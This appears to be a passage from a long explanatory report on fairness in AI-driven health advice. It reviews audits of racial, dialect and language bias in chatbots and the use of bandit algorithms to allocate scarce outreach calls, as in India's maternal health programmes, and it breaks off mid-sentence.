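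Dialect can affect advice even when the model does not connect it with race. OLMo never identified users of African American English as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Reading level may explain part of the effect, because the translation also made the text simpler, and a prompt's reading level helped to predict the answer for every model and topic. A user who gets worse advice for writing in a dialect is still worse off, whether or not the model guessed their race.

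An audit that uses only one name for a group can mistake the effect of that name for an effect of race. In the emergency pain cases, Gemma seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's, but nearly all the difference came from one of the two names Young and Matthews used for him. Other patients scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh.

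### Why the audits disagree

Young and Matthews suggest that newer models do better because developers now train them to avoid obvious bias. This probably explains part of the improvement, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. An earlier audit they cite found that race and sex did not affect GPT-4's pain ratings or opioid recommendations, although the same model had written stereotyped cases in a study by Zack and colleagues.

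Newer models have not improved on that writing test either. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through a problem before answering. Across 18 diseases, the share of patients o3-mini described as Black was typically 44 percentage points above the real share, and DeepSeek-R1's was 31 points above. GPT-4's had been 15 points above. The researchers read samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which mentioned that a disease was more common in some groups but did not use actual rates.

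The task therefore seems to affect bias at least as much as the age of the model does. Models are more likely to stereotype when asked to invent a typical patient, or to choose between two children who differ only in race, than when given a detailed case. In the emergency pain audit, medical details accounted for 86% to 100% of the variation in pain ratings. Tessler and colleagues found that differences between patients shrank when the dizziness cases contained clearer diagnostic information. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often leave out important details, so the advice they get may be more biased than audits with complete cases suggest.

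An audit's results, and how to interpret them, also depend on which patient characteristic the auditor changes. A doctor may have good reason to admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover, but race alone is rarely a good reason to admit someone. Young and Matthews cite an audit that compared models' emergency priorities with what later happened to patients. Mentioning homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

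Comparing effect sizes resolves some of the disagreement. Omar and colleagues found that being Black raised urgency scores by less than two points out of 100. Young and Matthews's opioid results could not have ruled out an effect that small, so the first audit's finding of significant bias does not conflict with the second's finding of no detectable bias. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* cites a review in which 10 of 11 studies that examined race or ethnicity found bias, but that count does not separate trivial differences from dangerous ones.

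### When the answer should change

A counterfactual audit can show that advice changed, but not whether it should have. If a chatbot suggested a diabetes test to Anita Rao only after she said she was Asian American, research on diabetes risk would support the change. The audit would also count it as a change if the chatbot raised its estimate of Denise Carter's kidney function because she is Black, which would repeat the old race correction.

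In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge language models' answers to health questions. They built EquityMedQA, seven sets totalling 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Some questions contain a false racial claim, to see whether the model will correct it. Others concern tropical diseases or health gaps in the United States. Two of the sets consist of pairs of questions that differ only in the person's identity or another detail, such as location.

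Doctors and health equity experts rated the answers of Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. They looked for six kinds of bias:

- information that is wrong for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring social causes of poor health
- accepting a biased premise
- withholding information or help from some groups

The equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health searches.

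The raters also judged whether the ideal answers to each pair of questions should differ. When they thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, there was no clear link between how similar the model's answers were and how much bias they reported. The equity experts were more likely than the doctors to think that the ideal answers should differ. Auditors therefore have to decide, at least partly, when advice should be tailored before they can count errors, because people who want the same advice for the same medical facts will accept fewer changes than people who want advice to fit a person's culture.

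Human raters also miss bias. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, but only one of five doctors and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also reported no bias in answers that recommended kidney formulas with a race multiplier. In a set of questions that all three groups rated, members of the public reported more bias than either professional group, but it is unclear whether they noticed real problems that the professionals missed.

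Giving every family the same advice can also be a problem. Wang and colleagues asked their seven chatbots how to prevent obesity in a child of unstated background, and checked whether the advice could suit families with different diets. Four never met this standard, and Claude did best, at 72%. A chatbot that recommended the same Mediterranean diet to every family would still get a perfect score in a counterfactual audit, because its advice would not change with the family's identity.

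### What a sound audit includes

Elena's insurer should first decide with doctors and members which answers ought to change with the user's identity, and why. The audit then needs cases where the advice should stay the same and cases where it should change. The insurer should record these decisions, the planned comparisons and the largest acceptable difference before anyone sees the results.

The cues should match what the app receives. If the app stores members' names and past messages, the auditor should test both, along with how members write, and report each result separately. The auditor should use several names for each group and give the reference patient the same type of cue as everyone else. Asking the model to guess the person's identity would show whether it recognises the cue.

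The auditor should run identical prompts repeatedly to measure the noise floor, but extra runs are no substitute for more cases. With six cases, the smallest p-value that the test used by Young and Matthews can produce is $2/2^6$, or about 0.03, which cannot survive a correction for seven comparisons. They give a formula for the smallest average difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

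$$\text{smallest detectable difference} = \frac{2.80 \times s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired answers. Suppose the auditor runs each version once and a yes-or-no answer changes in 10% of pairs, about equally in both directions. Then $s$ is about 0.32, and the audit needs about 314 cases to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 7,840 cases. With only 50 cases, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12.5 points, but would probably miss one smaller than about 9 points. Correcting for several comparisons raises all these requirements.

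The report should give the size of each difference and its margin of error, and state whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. It should also include full written answers, because a yes-or-no test would miss a confusing explanation or a stereotype. The auditor should test the app exactly as members use it, including its instructions, stored information and settings. The pain audit found large changes in opioid doses when the same model was run differently, so the insurer would need to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or how it runs.

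## Is health advice equally good in every language?

Elena Yoder can ask her insurer's chatbot a question in English or Spanish. The Spanish answer might contain more mistakes, or be correct but too stiff or technical for her to use. Even if it is accurate and clear, it might, for example, recommend an appointment next week when the English answer would recommend going to hospital. The strongest chatbots tested in 2026 were about as accurate in Spanish as in English, but weaker ones did badly in languages such as Zulu. There is also some evidence that recommendations change with the language, even when a chatbot rates the symptoms as equally severe.

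### How a multilingual accuracy test works

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) translated 2,070 health questions with expert answers into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. It put the questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, and checked the model's answers for correctness, consistency and verifiability.

To assess correctness, GPT-3.5 compared each of its own answers with the expert's and gave it one of four labels. It labelled 11 of its English answers as contradicting the expert, compared with 29 in Spanish, 66 in Chinese and 111 in Hindi. Medical experts checked 103 labels in each language and agreed with about 95% of those in English and Spanish. However, only one expert checked the Hindi labels.

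For consistency, the researchers asked each question ten times and measured how similar the answers were. One of their measures counts pairs of neighbouring words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of word pairs in two answers, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two answers that each have 80 word pairs and share 40 of them have a similarity of 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5's answers scored up to 51% lower on this measure in Hindi than in English, but only 3% lower on a measure of similarity in meaning, so the model was mostly varying its wording. Consistency also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

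Verifiability is a chatbot's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which matters when people ask it to check a claim they have heard. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.92 in English, 0.87 in Spanish, 0.68 in Chinese and 0.62 in Hindi on the largest set of questions.

### Newer models

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. The table shows average accuracy for five of the models on six sets of questions (600 in total). The models had to pick an answer from a list or judge how two medical statements were related.

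| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 88% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 87% | 84% | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 84% | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77% | 75% | 71% | 45% | 26% |
| MedGemma 27B | 77% | 73% | 64% | 61% | 41% |

Qwen2.5 was about as accurate as MedGemma in English, but its score in Zulu was probably no better than guessing. MedGemma was built for medicine, yet it lost far more accuracy outside English than the three general models at the top of the table. An insurer that chose a specialised medical model because it seemed safer could give some members worse answers.

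The models also wrote their own answers to 200 questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Another model, GPT-5.5, rated these answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 scored 4.19 in English, 4.39 in Spanish and 4.46 in Zulu, while Qwen2.5 scored 4.06 in English but only 1.95 in Zulu. Across ten models and all the open questions, about 53% of the Zulu answers had major fluency problems, and 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages.

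The scores for written answers are less reliable than the accuracy figures. When doctors rated a sample of the same answers, their average score for the Thai answers almost matched GPT-5.5's, but for the Japanese answers they averaged 4.68 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.93. Nobody made this check for Spanish, Swahili or Zulu.

Poor translation of the questions can also distort test results. The instructions to the experts gave the example of "bachelor's degree" translated as "single man's degree". Correcting the machine translations changed accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. A small gap between languages may therefore come from the translation rather than the model.

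*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models handled 180 patient cases in French and in English. Two doctors scored the models' diagnoses and reasoning out of 18. Four models scored 0.37 to 0.91 points higher in English, while OpenAI's o3 did about equally well in both languages. Most of the gap was in the reasoning, and only Llama 3.1 was significantly worse at the diagnosis itself in French. Translation is unlikely to explain the English advantage, because the researchers wrote the cases in French and then translated them into English.

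The gap may disappear on simpler questions. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, asked 11 chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. The chatbots were right 95.3% of the time in English and 93.8% in Chinese. The difference was not significant, but scores this high leave little room for a gap to show. English speakers don't always get the better version, since DeepSeek's answers were harder to understand in English than in Chinese.

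Average accuracy can also hide dangerous mistakes. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* reports on chatbot advice for people with diabetes who fast during Ramadan. About 77% of answers in English and 78% in Arabic fully matched medical guidelines. However, 19 of 138 Arabic answers were harmful or contradicted the guidelines, compared with 11 of 138 in English. This difference could be due to chance, but insurers should look for differences like it.

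### When the recommendation changes

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) tested whether models treat signs of depression as equally serious in English and Chinese. They told ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to answer as a bilingual person who grew up in either China or the United States. The model then read two short sentences in which a friend complains of poor concentration and low energy. It rated, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. They collected 100 responses for each combination of model, language and country, or 800 in all.

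The last column of the table shows partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that language explains after removing the effects of the country.

| Model and rating | English | Chinese | Explained by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, depression | 68.2 | 66.7 | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4o, recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, depression | 62.9 | 40.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, recommending a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 | 70% |

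The percentages are large partly because a model's repeated answers vary so little, so the differences in points are a better guide. ChatGPT's depression ratings were almost the same in both languages, and it was fairly likely to recommend a therapist in either. DeepSeek's differences are large enough to matter. It gave a depression rating of exactly 40 every time the prompt was in Chinese, and the researchers could not explain why. (They report a standardised difference of 76.9 for this rating, but their own figures give about 9.2.)

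Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found a similar change in emergency advice. Wong described a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times per language. The model's average severity rating was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language. The table shows how often the model recommended the emergency room.

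| Language | No location given | Patient said to be in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and then follows that country's medical customs. In Japan, for example, patients usually go to a clinic first. Two further tests support Wong's conclusion. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 7%, and translating the Japanese prompt into English raised it from 0% to 37%.

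But location can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% to 97% across languages when the patient was in the United States. With no location given, the difference between English and Spanish could also be due to chance. The experiment covered one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctor judged which advice was right.

Translating questions into English first might help models that are weak in other languages, but Wong's experiment suggests that this may also change the advice by removing a clue about where the patient lives. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, which found that most chatbots scored higher in English than in German, suggests translation as an option but calls for more research. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a comparison of Polish and English, notes that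 translation can introduce errors and raise privacy problems.

### Cultural fit or unequal care?

Some differences in advice between languages could be good tailoring. A person in Tokyo needs advice that works in Japan. Someone who would be ashamed to see a therapist might respond better to advice to talk to a family doctor first. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese–English bilinguals had more positive attitudes to mental health when they read about it in English, so the models may be reproducing a real difference in people's attitudes.

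That doesn't justify rating the same symptoms as less severe. If stigma keeps people from getting help, a chatbot that is less likely to suggest help in Chinese makes that worse. Language also changed DeepSeek's answers when the setting was always the United States. Its rating for recommending a therapist was about 73 in English and 56 in Chinese, although a bilingual American can see the same therapists whichever language they type in.

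Changing the language of a prompt also does not reliably make a model's answers reflect a particular culture. *Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) compared models' answers with an international survey of people's values. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the survey better when prompted in English than in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 did better in Chinese.

It is harder to say which language produced the better advice about depression, because two sentences about tiredness and poor concentration are weak evidence and the English ratings may have been too high. The models were also imitating a friend rather than advising a patient. Still, a health app should give the same assessment in both languages unless its developers can give a medical reason for the difference. It can explain the advice differently in each language, and it should use the location the user provides. Elena's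 insurer already has her address, so the chatbot doesn't need to guess her country from her Spanish.

### Translating a message or writing it afresh

Accurate advice can still be hard to use. A Spanish message may be grammatical but be based on foods, routines or worries that its readers don't have. Developers can translate and adapt an English message or write the Spanish one from scratch.

Pathak and colleagues wrote their exercise messages in English, and bilingual staff then adapted them into Spanish. The staff avoided literal translation, used the formal *usted* for "you", and left out regional words because the patients came from different parts of Latin America. The team kept the English messages at or below a sixth-grade reading level and simplified the Spanish in a similar way. Whenever they edited an English message, they made the same change in Spanish, so English and Spanish speakers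 received the same advice.

CareMessage, a non-profit, took the other approach for a 12-week diabetes programme, which Watterson, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) evaluated in *Improved Diabetes Care Management Through a Text-Message Intervention for Low-Income Patients*. CareMessage developed the Spanish version in Spanish from the start, after watching education sessions and holding focus groups with patients. Spanish speakers more often mentioned that family and traditional foods made it hard to change their habits, so the Spanish messages dealt with both. Some messages also took account of income. Patients worried about the cost of blood-sugar test strips, so one message, written with a doctor's guidance, told them they might be able to skip a day of testing to make the strips last.

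Patients in the two projects raised different concerns about family. A translated message might tell Elena to get healthy for her family's sake, but CareMessage's patients described family as one of the obstacles. In Pathak and colleagues' pilot, two of the eight patients disliked messages about family because they had no strong family ties, so the team changed "family" to "loved ones" in every message. Writing messages from scratch can reveal problems a translator would miss, but either method can produce stereotypes if nobody asks the readers.

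Watterson and colleagues compared 38 patients who received the texts with 140 who did not. Average blood sugar, measured as HbA1c, improved by 0.4 points more in the group that received the texts, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Patients were not assigned at random, and those who got the texts had higher blood sugar to begin with, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Patients who replied to more of the messages improved much more, but they may also have been more motivated. Four of the six Spanish speakers interviewed said the messages made them feel supported. One said that interpreters at appointments left things out and that the texts explained those things better.

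Neither project compared a translated message with one written from scratch, so the extra benefit of the second approach is unknown. That approach also means maintaining two sets of advice, which can become inconsistent when guidelines change. A sensible compromise would be to translate doses, dates and warning signs as exactly as possible, and to write the examples and encouragement from scratch with Spanish-speaking patients.

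### Why language is a poor stand-in for ethnicity

At the clinics in Watterson and colleagues' study, 145 of 210 patients were recorded as Hispanic or Latino, but only 117 mainly spoke Spanish. At least 28 of the Latino patients, about one in five, therefore mainly spoke English. A program that sent Spanish texts to everyone recorded as Latino would have sent these patients texts in the wrong language.

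Guessing ethnicity or culture from language is no safer. A Spanish speaker might come from Mexico, Argentina or Spain, and the foods and family customs in a message written for people from one country may mean little to someone from another. Elena's choice of Spanish settles which language the app should use, but it doesn't show what she eats, how she feels about her family or how likely she is to have diabetes.

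People's stated language preference is the least disputed basis for tailoring health advice. Supporters of cultural tailoring want advice that people can use, and opponents of race-based formulas can accept a change of language that leaves the medical content alone. People who favour fair use would also want Spanish speakers to do at least as well with the Spanish version as with the English one. That comparison has to include whether people understand the answer, because even an accurate answer in English doesn't help someone who can't read English.

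This makes asking about language easy to justify, even without a legal duty to provide language help. The app should ask separately about written messages and phone calls, since someone who speaks Spanish at home may prefer to read in English, and it should let people switch at any time. Dialect is harder to ask about because users of African American English, for example, are seldom asked how they want a chatbot to respond. People who choose Spanish have not agreed to worse advice, so the insurer should test the Spanish chatbot on the same cases as the English one and have Spanish-speaking doctors check for harmful answers.

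## Who gets scarce outreach when an algorithm decides

Elena Yoder's insurer can send a Spanish reminder to every member who asks for one without depriving anyone else. But its nurses can make only 300 calls for 5,000 overdue members, so calling one person means not calling another. The fair use condition, which requires that every group gain from its own predictions, cannot determine who should go without a call.

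Some health programmes use bandit algorithms to decide who gets scarce outreach. These algorithms learn from people's responses what to do next, while still trying alternatives. They have had some success, most clearly in a programme for mothers in India, but the trials provide little evidence on whether small or poorly served groups benefit as much as everyone else.

### How a bandit learns

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines has to choose between staying with the one that has paid best so far and trying others that might pay more. For a health app, the machines are different messages or times to call, and the reward is a reply, a longer walk or an answered call.

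The program chooses an action, records the response, updates its estimate of how well that action works, and chooses again. If it always chose the action with the best record, a run of bad luck could make it permanently stop using a good message. Many bandit algorithms therefore add a bonus for actions they have rarely tried.

Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, propose such a bonus for Kilkari, an Indian government programme that phones pregnant women and new mothers with a recorded health message each week. Kilkari makes up to nine attempts to reach a woman, at random times of day. Under the proposal, it would keep a record for each woman and call in the time slot $j$ with the highest value of

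$$\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \tau}{\nu_j}},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the share of calls she has answered in that slot, $\nu_j$ is the number of calls made in it, and $\tau$ is the total number of calls so far.

Suppose a woman has answered 8 of 16 morning calls and 1 of 4 evening calls. Mornings score 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11 and evenings score 0.25 + 1.22 = 1.47, so the program calls her next in the evening, even though she has answered a smaller share of evening calls. If she misses three more evening calls, evenings fall to 1.09 and mornings rise to 1.13, and the program goes back to mornings.

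### Why small groups can lose out

A bandit algorithm needs many responses, but a small group provides few. Suppose an app has 950 English-speaking users and 50 Spanish-speaking users. Each week it sends every user, in their own language, either a short reminder or a longer one that explains the test.

| Users | Respond to the short reminder | Respond to the longer reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 950 English speakers | 12% | 10% |
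| 50 Spanish speakers | 8% | 15% |
| Everyone | 11.8% | 10.3% |

A bandit that pools all the responses will end up sending everyone the short reminder, and Spanish speakers will respond about half as often as they could. The developers may not notice, because sending each group the reminder that works better for it would raise the overall response rate only from 11.8% to 12.15%. A separate bandit for Spanish speakers could learn to send them the longer reminder, but it would need 19 weeks to collect as much data on them as the app collects on English speakers in one week.

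A programme's other rules can make this worse. Kilkari removes women who, for six weeks in a row, listen to less than a quarter of the messages, to avoid wasting calls on wrong or disconnected numbers. According to Lalan and colleagues, more than half of the women who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 were out of the programme within six months. Some of them may have shared a family phone or been at work when the calls came. A bandit that learns only from the women who remain will have data mostly on those who are easiest to reach.

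Programmes can learn faster by assuming that people resemble one another. Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Call*, tested a bandit algorithm that assumes a few common patterns explain when most women can answer the phone. It uses each woman's answered and missed calls to estimate which mix of patterns fits her, so it doesn't have to try every time slot with every woman. This should work less well for women with unusual daily schedules.

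The trial covered about 13,000 women in two districts of Odisha. During two weeks in early 2025, women answered 46.3% of the calls timed by the bandit and 44.8% of the calls made at random times. The bandit's group had already been ahead by half a percentage point when both groups received random calls, so the real gain may be closer to 1 point. The analysis excluded women who dropped out.

The researchers had no demographic data, which protected the women's privacy but made it impossible to check whether the bandit worked worse for any social group.

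### Two trials of adaptive text messages

DIAMANTE tested a bandit on people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, using the exercise messages that Pathak and colleagues helped to write. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 participants, 40 of whom preferred Spanish. They had planned for 276, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment.

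One group received only a weekly question about mood. The other two also received messages about their step count and encouragement to walk. The program chose these messages at random for one group and used a bandit algorithm for the other. Each morning, the algorithm chose the type of message and the time of day based on the person's past steps, earlier messages and details such as age, gender and depression score. It kept a range of plausible effects for each option, drew a value at random from each range, and picked the option with the highest value. Options with little data have wide ranges, so the algorithm still picks them sometimes.

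The table shows the average daily steps that the researchers' statistical model estimated at the start and end of the 24 weeks.

| Group | People | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 55 | 3,197 | 3,803 | +606 (19%) |
| Random messages | 56 | 3,698 | 3,757 | +59 (1.6%) |
| Mood question only | 57 | 3,480 | 3,616 | +136 (3.9%) |

The bandit group improved significantly faster than the other two, but it started lowest and ended only 46 steps ahead of the random group. On the first day, its members averaged 2,277 steps, compared with 3,471 in the random group. People who start unusually low tend to improve anyway, so much of the gain may have been catching up. The statistical model also used the same rate of change for everyone in a group, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

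The bandit group also received more messages. The random program sent no encouragement on 24% of days, compared with 9% for the bandit. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from texting people more often, which can be done without an algorithm.

The bandit group's steps rose by 30.6% among patients from San Francisco's public clinics and by 12.2% among people who joined online. In the online group, the bandit did not do significantly better than random messages or the mood question alone. The clinic patients were more likely to speak Spanish and had less education, so their larger increase is an encouraging sign that adaptive messages can help people whom digital health programmes often miss. But Aguilera and colleagues did not report results by language, and the bandit group had only 13 Spanish speakers, too few for a reliable comparison.

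StayWell, a larger trial by some of the same researchers, found no clear benefit. It followed 1,121 adults for 60 days (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025, *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*). Everyone received a daily text asking them to rate their mood. Two groups also received mental health tips, chosen at random for one group and by an algorithm designed to raise each person's mood ratings for the other. The table shows how far average scores fell on standard questionnaires for depression (out of 24) and anxiety (out of 21).

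| Group | People | Fall in depression score | Fall in anxiety score | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tips | 378 | 3.14 | 2.94 | 74% |
| Random tips | 377 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 76% |
| Mood questions only | 366 | 2.66 | 2.18 | 81% |

The differences in depression and anxiety were not statistically significant, although the difference in anxiety came close. The group without tips answered significantly more mood questions than either of the other groups. Among people with milder depression, the adaptive tips reduced scores by 1.18 points more than random tips did, but this result came from one of several analyses the researchers added after seeing the main results.

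Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had too little data, because it learned about each person only from that person's own replies. It could choose among six kinds of tip or none, at three times of day, which makes 21 combinations. In 60 days, it could try each combination fewer than three times on average. The researchers think an algorithm that also learned from other participants might have done better.

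For minority users, an algorithm that learns from everyone brings back the problem of the short and long reminders. A compromise is to start with what has worked for similar people and give more weight to a person's own responses as they arrive. StayWell had only 69 Latino participants, too few to show whether this would help Latino users.

### Ranking people by what a call would change

DIAMANTE and StayWell could text everyone, so their algorithms had to decide only what to send and when. An insurer with 300 nurse calls also has to decide whom to call. Restless bandits are designed for this kind of problem. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) explains that, unlike in an ordinary bandit, each person's situation can change even when the program does nothing. For example, a woman who gets no call may stop listening to health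 messages, or start again on her own.

The program therefore has to predict what each woman will do with and without a call. Here are three invented women:

| Woman | Chance of listening next week without a call | With a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meera | 85% | 87% | 2 points |
| Kavita | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Sunita | 4% | 7% | 3 points |

A program that called the woman most likely to listen would choose Meera, who hardly needs a call. One that called the woman at greatest risk of dropping out would choose Sunita, though a call would do little for her. A restless bandit algorithm would choose Kavita.

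To take later weeks into account, most restless bandits use a score called the Whittle index. Imagine that the planner received a payment $\lambda$ for every week in which a woman got no call. The index is the smallest payment that would make not calling her as good as calling her:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{call})\}.$$

Here $s$ is whether she is currently listening, and $Q_\lambda$ is the total value expected from this week onwards, including the payments. If only next week mattered, Kavita's index would be about 0.30. Counting later weeks would usually raise it, because a woman who starts listening may continue. Each week, the program calls the $K$ women with the highest indexes, where $K$ is the number of calls available.

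### Five years of calls to mothers in India

SAHELI, the first restless bandit algorithm in regular use in public health, selected which mothers health workers would call. The mothers were enrolled in a Mumbai programme, run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN, that sends women recorded messages during pregnancy and their child's infancy. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care*, report that about 20,000 women enrolled each month, while health workers could make only 1,000 calls a week.

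Few women had received a call, so the researchers had little data on the effect of calls, a problem that Google Research's *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* also describes. They sorted past participants into 20 clusters by how their listening changed over time. The system then used details such as age, income and education to place each new woman in a cluster. Her chance of a call therefore depended partly on how women with a similar background had behaved, and the system's predictions could be wrong for a woman unlike them.

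*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the project from 2020 to 2025, by which time it had benefited more than 350,000 mothers. In a seven-week pilot with 23,003 women, the researchers counted how often women who had been listening stopped. Calls chosen by the restless bandit reduced this by 32% compared with no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by only 5%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the bandit and the rotation was less certain ($p$ = 0.098), so the pilot is better evidence that well-chosen calls work than that the bandit beats calling in rotation.

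The original version of the system was trained to predict each woman's listening as accurately as possible, and it chose calls from those predictions. The researchers then trained a new version to choose the calls that produced the most listening, even if this made some predictions worse. They compared the two in a trial with 9,000 women, divided equally between the original version, the new version and no calls. For six weeks, each version chose 300 women a week to receive calls. Without calls, there were 1,765 weekly lapses in listening. Calls chosen by the original version prevented 181, and those chosen by the new version prevented 560, or roughly one for every three calls. The new version's predictions need not be calibrated, so it would be unsafe to reuse them as estimates of an individual's risk.

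A later study tested whether the calls also affected health. Interviewers surveyed 1,554 mothers about three months after their due date, without knowing which women had received a call. The table shows average scores, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the desired answer.

| Question | Not called | Called | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
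| Knows the baby's birth weight | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Verma and colleagues describe all three improvements as significant, but the iron result misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The interviews also covered other topics, so the calcium result could be due to chance. Still, this is better evidence than most messaging studies offer, because the study measured more than whether people liked or listened to a message.

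ARMMAN wanted the calls to favour poorer and less educated women, and a check of SAHELI's choices found that they did. Women from households with a monthly income of 5,000 to 10,000 rupees made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those called. Women with little or no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those called. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, so nobody could check whether the system disadvantaged people on those grounds.

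The check counted calls rather than benefits, so it cannot show whether a call helped poorer women as much as others. It also could not reveal a problem among women whom SAHELI excluded. SAHELI left out anyone who had not listened to any message in six weeks, because their numbers were often wrong or out of service. This saved calls, but it would also have excluded a woman who had lost access to a phone for two months.

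### One hundred calls, two groups

SAHELI was designed to maximise listening, and its choices happened to favour poorer women. Elsewhere, the same aim could favour people who are already better off. Suppose an insurer can make 100 calls encouraging people to attend bowel cancer screening. Group A has 200 people, 60% of whom would attend without a call, and a call raises a person's chance of attending by 10 percentage points. Group B has 100 people, 40% of whom would attend without a call, and a call raises a person's chance by 6 points.

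| Rule | Calls to A | Calls to B | Extra people screened | Attendance in A | Attendance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen as many people as possible | 100 | 0 | 10 | 65% | 40% |
| Call the same share of each group | 67 | 33 | 8.7 | 63% | 42% |
| Share calls by number of likely non-attenders | 57 | 43 | 8.3 | 63% | 43% |
| Help the worst-off group first | 0 | 100 | 6 | 60% | 46% |

Assigning calls to screen as many people as possible gives group B none and widens the attendance gap from 20 points to 25. Giving group B priority for calls narrows the gap to 14 points, but four fewer people get screened. Calling the same share of each group reduces the number of people screened by little more than one, though it barely changes the gap.

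Giving each group an equal share of calls can also waste some of them. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a diabetes programme with a limited supply of blood-sugar monitors. Some patients are motivated enough to improve without one, so giving their group an equal share takes monitors away from people who need them.

The table gives every screening equal value, but their values may differ. If people in group B were more likely to have an undetected cancer, six screenings there could save more lives than ten in group A. The two rules at the extremes would agree if a screening in group B were worth at least 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times as much as one in group A. An insurer that measures only attendance could therefore see a conflict between efficiency and fairness where there isn't one.

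### Two formal rules and what they cost

Killian and colleagues turn two ideas of fairness into rules for a restless bandit. Let $V_g(b_g)$ be the total outcome for group $g$ when it receives $b_g$ calls, and let $n_g$ be the number of people in it. The usual aim is to maximise the sum of the groups' outcomes. The maximin rule instead maximises the average outcome of the worst-off group:

$$\max_{b} \; \min_g \frac{V_g(b_g)}{n_g}.$$

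A program can do this by assigning calls one at a time, each to the group worst off at that point. In the 100-call example, group B starts at 40% and reaches only 46%, so it gets every call. It would still get every call if each one raised the recipient's chance of being screened by only a tenth of a percentage point, although all 100 calls together would then produce an average of 0.1 extra screenings. Killian and colleagues acknowledge that this inflexibility is the main criticism of the rule.

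The other rule, called maximum Nash welfare, maximises the product of the groups' outcomes:

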